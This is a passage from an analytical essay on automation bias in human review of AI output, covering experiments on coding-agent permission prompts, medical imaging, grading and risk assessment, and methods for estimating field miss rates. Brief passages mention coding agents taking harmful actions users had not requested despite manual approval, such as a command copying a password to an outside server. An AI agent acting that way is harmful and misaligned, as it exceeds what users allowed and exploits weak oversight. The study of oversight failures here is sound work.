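Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people might mean by oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were, which the researchers measured by asking for ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly did to check the work, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running tests of their own.
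- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks and missed it in the other 43 (61%). Their confidence hardly differed whether they fixed it or missed it. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, and in 79% of the missed cases they rated it 4 or 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness distinguished catches from misses somewhat better. Participants who caught one defect and missed the other generally said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

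In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the required tests. The researchers traced where each attempt stopped, and the 43 misses break down as follows.

| Where the check broke down | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
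| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider how refunds might go wrong. A log that recorded only whether someone had run a test would not have distinguished between these three checks.

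Automation bias accounts for between 6 and 29 of the 43 misses (14% to 67%), depending on how one counts a weak check. The six participants who relied only on the required tests fit the definition well, since they could have read the code and the requirements. The 23 generic checks are harder to classify. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work, which is another way of relying on it, while others ran the code themselves but chose an uninformative example. In the remaining 14 cases, participants examined relevant evidence and still failed.

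The 61% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the charges task but only 8% in another. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The study didn't measure how participants coded without AI, so some might have made the same mistakes in code they wrote themselves.

After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were more likely to lead them to the defect. One participant began to suspect a trap in the questions, which is a reason to expect people who don't know they are in an experiment to do worse.

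### The shortcuts reviewers take

People also often mistake a weak check for a strong one outside the laboratory. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review that argues for redesigning agents around their overseers' needs, gives several examples. People take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

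The examples about developers come from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced users of coding agents. Some also skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. The users tended to trust the agent most where they knew least. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing all the lines and finding that "they looked legit". Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, which is reassuring only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

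Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because agents produce more than anyone can read. A shortcut is reasonable when it usually gives the right answer, but each of these fails in a predictable kind of case. A reviewer who reads only the plan won't see where the agent departs from it, and one who relies on passing tests will miss errors the tests don't cover.

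People who review an agent's code carefully can still be careless about its actions. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code afterwards can't make up for this, since a command that copies a password to an outside server may leave no trace in the code.

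### Fatigue, missing evidence and low stakes

Mitchell and colleagues list approval fatigue, the volume of information and automation bias as separate difficulties. They overlap because the definition of automation bias doesn't depend on why someone fails to check. A user who approves a command unread shows automation bias whether they are tired or think the task doesn't matter. A user who lacks the evidence needed to check the command does not, because checking wasn't possible.

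Fatigue within the session explains few of the misses in Anthropic's experiment. If all the testers had caught dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, reducing the 910 misses by 36, or 4%. Testers missed 95% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, compared with 83% early in the session. But they may have brought a habit of approving from their earlier work, which the experiment couldn't detect.

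Some evidence from real projects suggests that people approve AI agents' work more readily as they review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their latest. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the researchers didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, good reviewers would also have approved more changes and made fewer comments.

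Many real approval prompts leave out evidence the user needs to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)* notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, so there was no prompt at which automation bias could occur.

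This explanation fits Anthropic's experiment less well. The company describes the commands as clearly dangerous, and its automated check recognised 89% of them. A tester who read and understood the prompt could probably have recognised the danger from it, but some testers may not have understood it.

Low stakes probably contributed, since the testers had no project of their own to lose. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious ones would get more checking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), practitioners similarly said that their scrutiny depended on the importance of the task and the consequences of the action, as well as on trust and time pressure.

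Developers' accounts of high-stakes work are less reassuring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to report approving actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of the others), and heavier use of agents didn't explain the difference. These are self-reports, and people who know the risks may simply be more honest about their habits. Still, the results make it hard to assume that the testers' miss rate would fall to an acceptable level on real projects.

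The company could separate carelessness from lack of knowledge by also showing similar testers the same commands outside a coding session and asking which ones are dangerous. If they recognised 90%, about 76 of the 86 percentage points in the miss rate would come from how people behave at a permission prompt. If they recognised only 30%, that figure would fall to about 16 points, and most of the misses would have happened even if the testers had read carefully.

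## Can a laboratory rate be converted into a field rate?

A company whose developers use a coding agent might want to use the 86% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment to estimate the miss rate of its own staff. Any such conversion assumes that something is the same in the laboratory and the workplace, such as how people behave under given conditions, or the ratio of errors made with wrong advice to errors made without advice. Most conversions also need local measurements, which can take as much work to collect as measuring the miss rate directly.

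### Reweighting by working conditions

If a laboratory has measured the miss rate separately under each condition that matters, we can average those rates using the mix of conditions at work:

$$m_{\text{field}} = \sum_z m_{\text{lab}}(z)\,w_{\text{field}}(z)$$

Here $z$ is a condition, such as being early or late in a session, and $w_{\text{field}}(z)$ is the share of field work that people do under that condition. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the company's developers did 30% of their reviewing early and 70% late, they would catch 0.30 × 17% + 0.70 × 5% = 8.6% of dangerous commands and miss about 91%.

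The 30/70 split is an assumption, but the company could replace it with figures from its logs. The company would also need to know when the agent makes errors, because the weights should strictly be shares of errors, not of reviewing time. If the agent proposed dangerous commands twice as often late in a session as early on, 82% of them would come late, and developers would catch 7.1% of them instead of 8.6%.

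*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out when this kind of calculation is justified. In its main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, they can average the age-specific effects, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers of that age.

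The calculation can fail if the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. New Yorkers with a given level of proficiency may be older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same level, and age determines how they respond. The researchers can't detect this problem by comparing the two cities' proficiency scores. They have to know why the scores differ, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion, not a statistical one.

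The number of prompts in a session could be a stand-in of this kind. The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% could come from tiredness or from habit. If testers become careless because they are tired, a developer who has just started work may behave like a tester who has just started. But if the cause is habit, months of approving harmless commands may make the same developer behave like a tester at the end of a session, and the company's catch rate could be 5% all day.

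The weights must also describe work with the AI system in place. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a drug that changes a biological marker, which in turn affects a disease. To average over levels of the marker, researchers need the levels people have when they take the drug. Similarly, a benefits office that introduces AI recommendations may double each official's caseload, so the share of hurried reviews in records from before the change would be the wrong weight.

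A bigger difficulty is that the failure rate could depend on stakes, experience, the rarity of errors, time with the tool and the ease of checking. Even with only two levels of each condition, there are 32 combinations, and no experiment on automation bias has measured close to that many. Leaving a condition out means assuming either that it has no effect or that its levels are equally common in the laboratory and the field.

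For example, a clinic could reweight Dratsch and colleagues' mammography results by experience. If inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists read 10%, 30% and 60% of its images, the error rate on wrongly labelled images would be 63%. That figure adjusts for the experience of the clinic's staff, but it still comes from a test in which 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

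Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers tend to list threats to external validity because it looks prudent, and avoid stating the assumptions under which a result would carry over because that invites criticism. For a reweighted miss rate, the assumption is that people under the same measured conditions behave the same way in the laboratory and the field. The company has no evidence for this, so its 91% is a guess.

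### Carrying over a ratio

Another approach is to measure how often local staff err without advice and multiply by the increase that experimenters found when the advice was wrong. The best-known figure for this increase is 26%, which Goddard calculated by pooling four studies for a thesis on automation bias in clinical decision support. Hillson, Southern and Tsai each gave some readers of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) a wrong computer interpretation. Sowan tested whether nurses noticed errors in drug orders.

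| Study | Errors without the computer's advice | Errors with wrong advice | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, ECGs | 40 / 57 = 70% | 55 / 63 = 87% | 1.24 | 17 points |
| Southern, ECGs | 25 / 98 = 26% | 45 / 112 = 40% | 1.57 | 15 points |
| Sowan, drug orders | 29 / 72 = 40% | 38 / 72 = 53% | 1.31 | 12.5 points |
| Tsai, ECGs | 78 / 180 = 43% | 93 / 180 = 52% | 1.19 | 8 points |
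| All four | 172 / 407 = 42% | 231 / 427 = 54% | 1.26 (pooled) | 12 points |

Wrong advice made errors 1.26 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so the 26% is a relative increase, not a failure rate. Among people who received wrong advice, 54% of decisions were wrong.

If the benefits official, working without advice, would err on 30% of the claims that the AI system gets wrong, the predicted miss rate with advice is 1.26 × 30% = 38%, or between 33% and 43% using the ends of the interval. The baseline has to be the official's error rate on those claims, which may be harder than average. If the official would err on only 5% of all claims, using that figure would give a prediction of 6% instead of 38%.

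The ratio of doctors' error rate with advice to their error rate without it might carry over to the field better than either rate, because some influences affect both rates. Blurry ECGs or fatigue, for example, raise both. If they raise both by the same proportion, the ratio stays the same.

But the four studies don't show that this happens. Goddard found no significant variation between their ratios, but adding a constant 12 percentage points fits the same data at least as well as multiplying by 1.26. At a baseline of 30%, the two rules predict similar miss rates of 42% and 38%, but at 5% they predict 17% and 6%. At baselines above 79%, multiplying gives a miss rate over 100%.

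The ratio depends on how difficult the task is, which is one of the things it was supposed to cancel out. In Skitka's flight simulation, the gauges were easy to read. Aided students followed 65% of the wrong directives, while unaided students got practically all of the same events right, so the ratio was very large. ECGs are hard to read, and many of the doctors would have been wrong anyway, so wrong advice could add fewer errors.

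The pooled studies also have weaknesses. Sowan's control group checked handwritten orders instead of computer-generated ones, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in format. Tsai's 360 decisions came from 30 physicians, but the pooled interval treats every decision as independent, so its precision is doubtful.

Goddard's thesis also reports the range of 6% to 11% for switches from right answers to wrong ones, which comes from four studies. Like Rosbach and colleagues' 7%, it is a share of all cases, including those where the computer was right, and very few of the healthcare studies Goddard reviewed reported how often the computer was wrong. In one of the four, doctors made 21 such switches in 272 cases. That is 15% of the cases where the advice could mislead them if half of it was wrong, but 77% if a tenth was wrong.

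### Multiplying a nominal error probability

Engineers in the nuclear industry have long needed to estimate how often people fail in situations that almost never occur. They use human reliability analysis, in which they take a nominal error probability for a type of task and multiply it by factors for the conditions in which people do it. Each factor is in effect a ratio of error rates that they carry over to the situation they are assessing.

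A widely used version is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Williams introduced in 1985. Its formula is

$$P = P_0 \prod_i \left[(E_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\right]$$

$P_0$ is the nominal probability, and $E_i$ is the most that condition $i$ could multiply it by. The analyst judges the proportion of that maximum effect that applies, $a_i$, from 0 to 1.

HEART has nine task types and 38 error-producing conditions. HPOG's industry briefing note *Human reliability analysis* gives a nominal error probability of 0.16 for a complex task requiring high comprehension and skill. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives maximum multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom.

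Reviewing benefits claims could count as a task of this type. If an analyst judges that a tenth of the time-pressure effect applies, its factor is (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2. If half of the boredom effect applies, its factor is (1.4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 1.2. The predicted error probability is then 0.16 × 2 × 1.2 = 0.38, close to the 40% miss rate in the benefits example. But setting time pressure at three tenths would give 0.77, and setting it at the maximum would give 2.1, which is impossible for a probability. An analyst who already had a miss rate in mind could find a judgement about time pressure that produced it.

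The multipliers come largely from experiments, so their external validity is also in question. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers that met their criteria, including at least ten participants per condition and usable error data. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, some because new evidence supported them and others because no published evidence challenged them. They raised the multiplier for each unnecessary team member from 1.03 to 1.2, based on two older studies and one of driving tests taken with another candidate present. They report no multiplier for relying on automated advice.

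Multiplying the factors also assumes that each condition has the same proportional effect regardless of the other conditions. Molloy and Parasuraman's results contradict this for monitoring, because detection got worse over half an hour only among people who had other tasks to do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collection of human-error data has a separate table for the combined effects of several conditions.

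Researchers have tested predictions of this kind against the performance of reactor crews. An international study put 14 crews through simulated accidents at the Halden reactor project, and the NRC published the study's conclusions. A smaller US study used four crews. Teams of analysts used various methods to predict how likely crews were to fail at particular actions, such as isolating a leaking steam generator in time. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) compares these predictions with what the crews did.

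For one type of accident in the international study, predictions for the same action varied by a factor of about 30 to 100, even without the highest and lowest. For the other type, they varied about tenfold. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic. If predictions of a reviewer's miss rate differed a hundredfold, one analyst might predict 0.9% and another 90%.

The analysts did much better at ranking the actions. They mostly gave higher failure probabilities to the harder ones, although they tended to underestimate how often crews would fail at the hardest. Crews that missed the first deadline for an action carried it out shortly afterwards, but many analysts had assumed that these crews would be more likely to miss a later deadline too.

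Bell and Williams cite validation studies which concluded that HEART's assessments broadly correlate with known data. A hospital could use such a correlation to judge which of two review procedures is probably riskier, but not to estimate how often either will fail. Even with a perfect prediction of the simulator results, engineers would still have had to convert them into control-room failure rates, because the simulator scenarios were harder than those in standard risk assessments and the criteria for success were often stricter.

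### How far the error frequency moves the answer

The field failure rate depends on both how often the AI system errs and how often reviewers miss those errors, so even a perfect conversion of the miss rate would not be enough to calculate it. The table shows uncaught errors per million reviewed decisions.

| Miss rate | AI system wrong in 1 of 100 outputs | AI system wrong in 1 of 10,000 outputs |
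|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 40 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 90 |

If an organisation knows only that its figures fall within this table, its field failure rate could be anywhere from 10 to 9,000 per million. Knowing the exact miss rate would narrow this to a hundredfold range, and knowing the exact error frequency would narrow it to a ninefold range. Most organisations would therefore learn more from checking a sample of the AI system's outputs for errors than from refining a laboratory miss rate.

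The error frequency also gives an upper bound on the field failure rate without any assumptions about the reviewer. A reviewer can't miss more errors than the AI system makes, so a system that is wrong once in 10,000 outputs has a field failure rate of at most 100 per million outputs.

A laboratory miss rate can still serve as a prior, a starting estimate that local evidence corrects. Suppose two analysts rely on different experiments, so one starts at 40% and the other at 80%, and both give their starting estimate as much weight as ten observed errors. If reviewers then catch all of the first ten errors in a local test, the estimates fall to 20% and 40%, which is still a twofold difference. If reviewers instead miss 96 of 320 errors, the estimates are 30.3% and 31.5%, and the choice of experiment hardly matters.

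### Planting errors in real work

An organisation can collect that local evidence with seeded errors, as long as it removes them before they do any harm.

The number of seeded errors needed depends on how low a miss rate the test has to establish. If reviewers catch all of 300, the miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1%, because someone with a miss rate of 1% would have only a 5% chance of catching every one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If reviewers catch all of ten, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Similarly, for actions that every crew in the reactor studies performed successfully, the evidence ruled out failure probabilities above about 0.1 but left open a range of about three orders of magnitude below that.

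When reviewers do miss some errors, the sample size $n$ for estimating a miss rate $m$ to within a margin $\delta$, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,m(1-m)}{\delta^2}$$

For a miss rate of 30% and a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives a sample of 323 errors. Halving the margin raises this to almost 1,300. The formula treats every decision as independent, so an organisation whose reviewers have widely different miss rates needs to spread the errors over many reviewers.

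Without seeding, the benefits office would have to wait for natural errors and have experts find them. To find 320 errors, the experts would have to redo about 16,000 claims at an error frequency of 2%, or 3.2 million at 1 in 10,000.

Seeding can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports two experiments in which volunteers, mostly students, searched images for a target that appeared in 4% of them. In one condition, the experimenters raised this share to 44% by adding images with targets, called catch trials. Participants knew about the added images and received feedback on them.

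Participants found more of the targets in the ordinary images, but they also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, where the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumours, the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. Participants had become more willing to report a target but showed little sign of being better at recognising one.

The catch trials may not account for the whole change. Two people viewed each image independently in the comparison condition, but only one did in the condition with catch trials, and the rules for reviewing answers also differed. A rise from 4% to 44% is also far larger than most workplaces would need.

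However, even modest seeding could distort the measured miss rate. Adding 323 errors to the benefits office's 10,000 claims would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to about 5%. By the formula for the best criterion, an official who counts both kinds of mistake equally would then miss 55% of errors instead of 70%. The office would measure a miss rate of 55%, but the rate would return to 70% once the seeding stopped.

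The office could avoid most of this by adding only 20 errors per 10,000 claims, but it would then need about 160,000 claims to reach 323 added errors. Evans and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they inserted mammograms into routine screening over nine months. The office could instead seed errors permanently, as airports do with fictitious weapons. Any extra vigilance would then be part of normal work, and the measured rate would apply for as long as the seeding continued.

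Seeded errors also have to resemble the errors that the AI system makes. A random sample of outputs that experts have redone is a better source of examples than the log of errors that reviewers caught, because it includes errors that reviewers accepted. The log is the easiest source to use, but its errors are likely to be easier to spot, so reusing them would make the miss rate look too low.

Experts have to check outputs anyway to estimate how often the AI system makes errors. Seeding measures only the miss rate, because the office decides how many errors to plant. If experts redo 300 outputs and find no errors, the error frequency is probably below 1%, but they would need to redo about 30,000 without finding an error to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. For very reliable systems, these checks are likely to be the most expensive part of estimating a field failure rate.

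### Why incident reports don't give a rate

Incident reports describe failures in real work, but they usually can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they rarely include how many decisions people reviewed without an incident. Twelve reports of harmful approvals would mean 1,200 per million if they came from 10,000 reviewed decisions, and 12 per million if they came from a million.

The count of failures is usually incomplete too, because someone has to notice an error, connect it to the AI system and decide to report it. A wrongly refused benefit may never lead to a report if the claimant doesn't appeal, while a deleted database almost certainly will. If people report one failure in ten, the twelve reports represent 120 failures. A campaign that encouraged reporting could make oversight appear to get worse even if nothing else had changed.

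Reports are even less useful for calculating a miss rate, because people have little reason to report an error that a reviewer caught. A collection of only missed errors would give a miss rate of 100%, however good the reviewers were.

Counting the work as well as the failures allows an organisation to calculate a failure rate. Goddard cites a study of ten general practices in England that recorded 940 errors of all kinds, from prescriptions to communication. Because the researchers also knew the number of appointments, they could express this as a rate of 7.56%, which implies about 12,400 appointments. The rate leaves out errors that nobody noticed. An organisation that recorded the AI errors its reviewers had let through, and how much work they had reviewed, would therefore have a minimum for its field failure rate.

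## Which conclusions do the experiments support?

An organisation without local measurements can't estimate its own miss rate from a laboratory one, but many useful conclusions don't depend on the size of the rate. For example, a hospital choosing between two review procedures needs to know which one lets fewer errors through, but it often doesn't need to know how many.

### Direction and size

The result of an automation bias experiment may not hold elsewhere if any of four things differ: the people (students or radiologists), the treatment (the advice and how the system displays it), the outcome (a grade typed into a survey or one on a school report) and the setting (a test session or a clinic). Using the measured effect size to predict the effect elsewhere requires an assumption about each.

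Some of these assumptions are easier to defend than others. If an experiment included both novices and experts, a hospital can reweight the results to match its own staff. But reweighting can't estimate how consequences for mistakes would have changed the results if no participant faced any.

Applying only the direction of an experimental effect to the field requires weaker assumptions than applying its size. Suppose that wrong advice raised people's error rates by between 8 and 38 percentage points in a set of experiments, and that the true figure for a benefits office lies in that range. Then wrong advice also increases errors in the office, though the exact amount is unknown. Researchers can make the assumption about the range more plausible by including some conditions in which they expect a smaller effect than at work and some in which they expect a larger one. If the office's true figure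 falls outside the range, or if the range includes zero, even the direction is uncertain.

The table lists five conclusions that people draw from the experiments, starting with the one that needs the least evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Competent reviewers sometimes miss errors they could have caught | One well-documented case |
| Wrong advice makes decisions worse than no advice | The same cases judged with and without the advice |
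| Reviewers do worse in one condition than in another | Comparable people doing the same task, with only the condition changed |
| A remedy helps | A comparison with and without the remedy that counts wrongful rejections as well as misses |
| A given share of errors gets through | A representative sample of the system's errors, reviewed under working conditions |

### "A human will check"

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou on the standard reassurance about AI: "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". If this means that a human will catch every error, a single missed error is enough to refute it.

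In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the reassurance on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

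A teacher who left the harsh grade at 5 would be three points away from the fair grade. On average, teachers ended up 1.4 points away when the researchers attributed the grade to a colleague and 1.6 points away when they attributed it to an AI system. About half of the error therefore remained after review by people who only had to count correct answers. These averages are not miss rates, because they would be much the same whether half of the teachers corrected the grade fully and the rest left it unchanged, or all of them corrected it halfway. Some teachers may also have had a reason to weight some answers more than others.

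The NHS readers whom Taib and colleagues tested are a clearer counterexample, since when using AI they missed cancers they had found without it. Failures also occur outside experiments. For example, some Claude Code sessions caused harm that users hadn't requested, despite manual approval.

So the reassurance is false if it means that reviewers always catch errors, but it could still be true if it means that they usually do, because even a reviewer who catches 99 errors in 100 misses one.

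### Wrong advice against no advice

Several well-known experiments, including those by Dratsch and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues, didn't measure how people performed without advice, so they can't show that wrong advice is worse than none. The teacher experiment can't show this either, because every teacher saw a suggested grade.

The four studies that Goddard pooled did include people without the computer's advice, and in all four, people with wrong advice made more errors. We can ask how many of the four results are solid individually. For each study, a standard test gives a $p$-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if wrong advice had no effect. From smallest to largest, the values are 0.011, 0.012, 0.057 and 0.066. To test whether wrong advice did harm in at least $r$ of $K$ studies, we multiply the $r$-th smallest value by a correction for having looked at several:

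$$\tilde{p}_{(r)} = (K - r + 1)\,p_{(r)}$$

If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, we use the earlier value instead. This gives 0.04 for harm in at least two of the four studies, and 0.11 both for at least three and for all four. By the usual 5% standard, the data support harm in at least two studies. Even that result is borderline, since a slightly more cautious test would push the value over 5%. The calculation also treats each doctor's decisions as independent.

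Other experiments provide much stronger evidence. Skitka's students and the NHS readers both missed far more when an aid gave no alert than when they had no aid. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Lyell and colleagues in which prescribing errors increased by 56.9% when a system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable. The sentence citing the study doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points, which greatly affects the size of the effect but not its direction.

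Wrong advice does harm on average, but there are exceptions. Kim and colleagues found no effect on very experienced radiologists, and the NHS readers did better with AI on healthy cases that it had falsely marked. A hospital staffed entirely by experts like these couldn't be sure whether wrong advice would make them more or less accurate.

### Who does worse?

Experiments that randomly assign people to conditions can show that one condition is worse than another. Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with variable automation reliability this way. Comparisons between types of people are much harder to interpret, because researchers cannot randomly assign traits such as expertise.

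*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants used three visible features to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the advice was labeled as AI, the public switched to a wrong answer in 143 of 1,592 easier trials (9.0%), and the cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

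Those totals appear to include trials on which the advice was right, where following it couldn't produce an error. On trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. These rates still include trials on which the participant's first answer was already wrong, so they had no right answer to abandon. In practice rounds, the public answered correctly 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the later trials were as accurate as in practice, the public abandoned about 35% of their right answers after wrong advice and the cadets about 11%. The public's rate could be 9%, 18% or 35%, depending on which trials are counted, but the cadets' rate is lower in each case.

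The reason for the difference is less clear. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to the system's, so following the advice may be sensible. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this problem, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022, in nine countries, while the cadets took it in 2025. We can conclude that these cadets switched to wrong answers less often than these members of the public, but not that military training caused the difference, which the paper itself says it can't prove.

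Its figures for algorithm aversion are harder to use. It counts 718 rejections of correct advice by the public. If half of the 1,592 trials had correct advice, that would be about 90% of the trials with correct advice. Many of these people had probably already given the right answer and kept it.

A randomised comparison within the same study is more convincing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public changed theirs about equally often (11.7% and 11.4%). These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they show that the cadets took the adviser's testing into account, but not whether they made fewer errors as a result.

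In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) looked at who took part in studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Of the studies that found it, five used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and two used experts on tasks unlike their normal work. Another three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence. (This breakdown adds up to ten, not nine.) All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on tasks from their own field.

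Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that participants with no stake in a task have little reason to review the AI's recommendations properly. That is plausible, but most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict outcomes such as whether someone would reoffend, and Ziadeh and Knoche note that harder tasks can increase reliance on AI. Experts are also difficult to recruit, so a study of experts may be too small to detect automation bias. The studies also had different designs, and Tyson shows in *Sign congruence external validity and replication* that comparing even the direction of results across studies can mislead unless they have essentially the same design.

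Other evidence suggests that expertise doesn't protect people. DHInsights, a health technology site, reports experiments in which physicians gave a treatment to fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. In one experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the treatment didn't work, even though patients recovered equally often without it. They did no better than lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers.

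The teacher experiment varied only the stated source of the grade. When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought it came from an AI system than if they thought it came from a colleague. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The conclusion that people defer more to AI than to a colleague is therefore too broad, even for these teachers on this task.

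The researchers' explanation of the result has weaker support than the result. They attribute over half of the effect to teachers' views of the AI system's ability and responsibility. But teachers gave these ratings after entering their grades, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify leaving a grade unchanged. The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that teachers generally rated the AI system less favourably than the colleague.

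Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI grades. Many people who review AI output at work are likely to fit that description, so an employer's most enthusiastic AI users may not be its best reviewers.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal is to have reviewers reach their own decision before the AI system shows its recommendation. Many public bodies show the recommendation first. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without recording a judgement of their own.

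Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgement. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system assessed the first two correctly, but its assessment of the third contradicted the statements. The wrong assessment made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own judgement.

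Part of this result, the comparison of accuracy, measures only the effect of seeing the wrong assessment. People who judged first hadn't yet seen it when they gave that judgement, so it couldn't have misled them. The other group had already seen it. A test of the remedy has to compare decisions that both groups make after seeing the assessment, such as whether to confirm or change it.

Two earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues cite support the remedy more directly. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then made another. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the carbohydrate content of meals, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it.

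The results from Pesapane and colleagues seem to contradict this, because deciding first barely changed how often their mammogram readers followed the altered recommendation. But with only 180 cases in each condition, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 percentage points in favour of deciding first to 8 against, and the real uncertainty is wider still because there were only six readers. The study is therefore compatible with a useful benefit, though it shows that deciding first doesn't guarantee that even specialists will reject an altered recommendation.

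Having reviewers decide before they see the AI system's output probably reduces errors in some tasks, but we don't know whether it does so for professionals reading medical images. It also takes more time, since reviewers have to do the work that the AI system was supposed to save them. Busy reviewers might just enter a quick guess, which would lose the benefit of deciding first.

The evidence for other remedies is similarly uneven. Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors among the students Skitka tested. Adding extra targets to visual searches increased both catches and false alarms, so counting only misses would have made it look like a clear success.

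Giving reviewers better evidence may be safer than trying to change their attitude to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better on average when they had patient information that the AI lacked, but not when they had the AI's predictions. The study didn't directly test whether radiologists catch more AI errors this way, but the extra information gives them something to check the AI against.

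### A given share gets through

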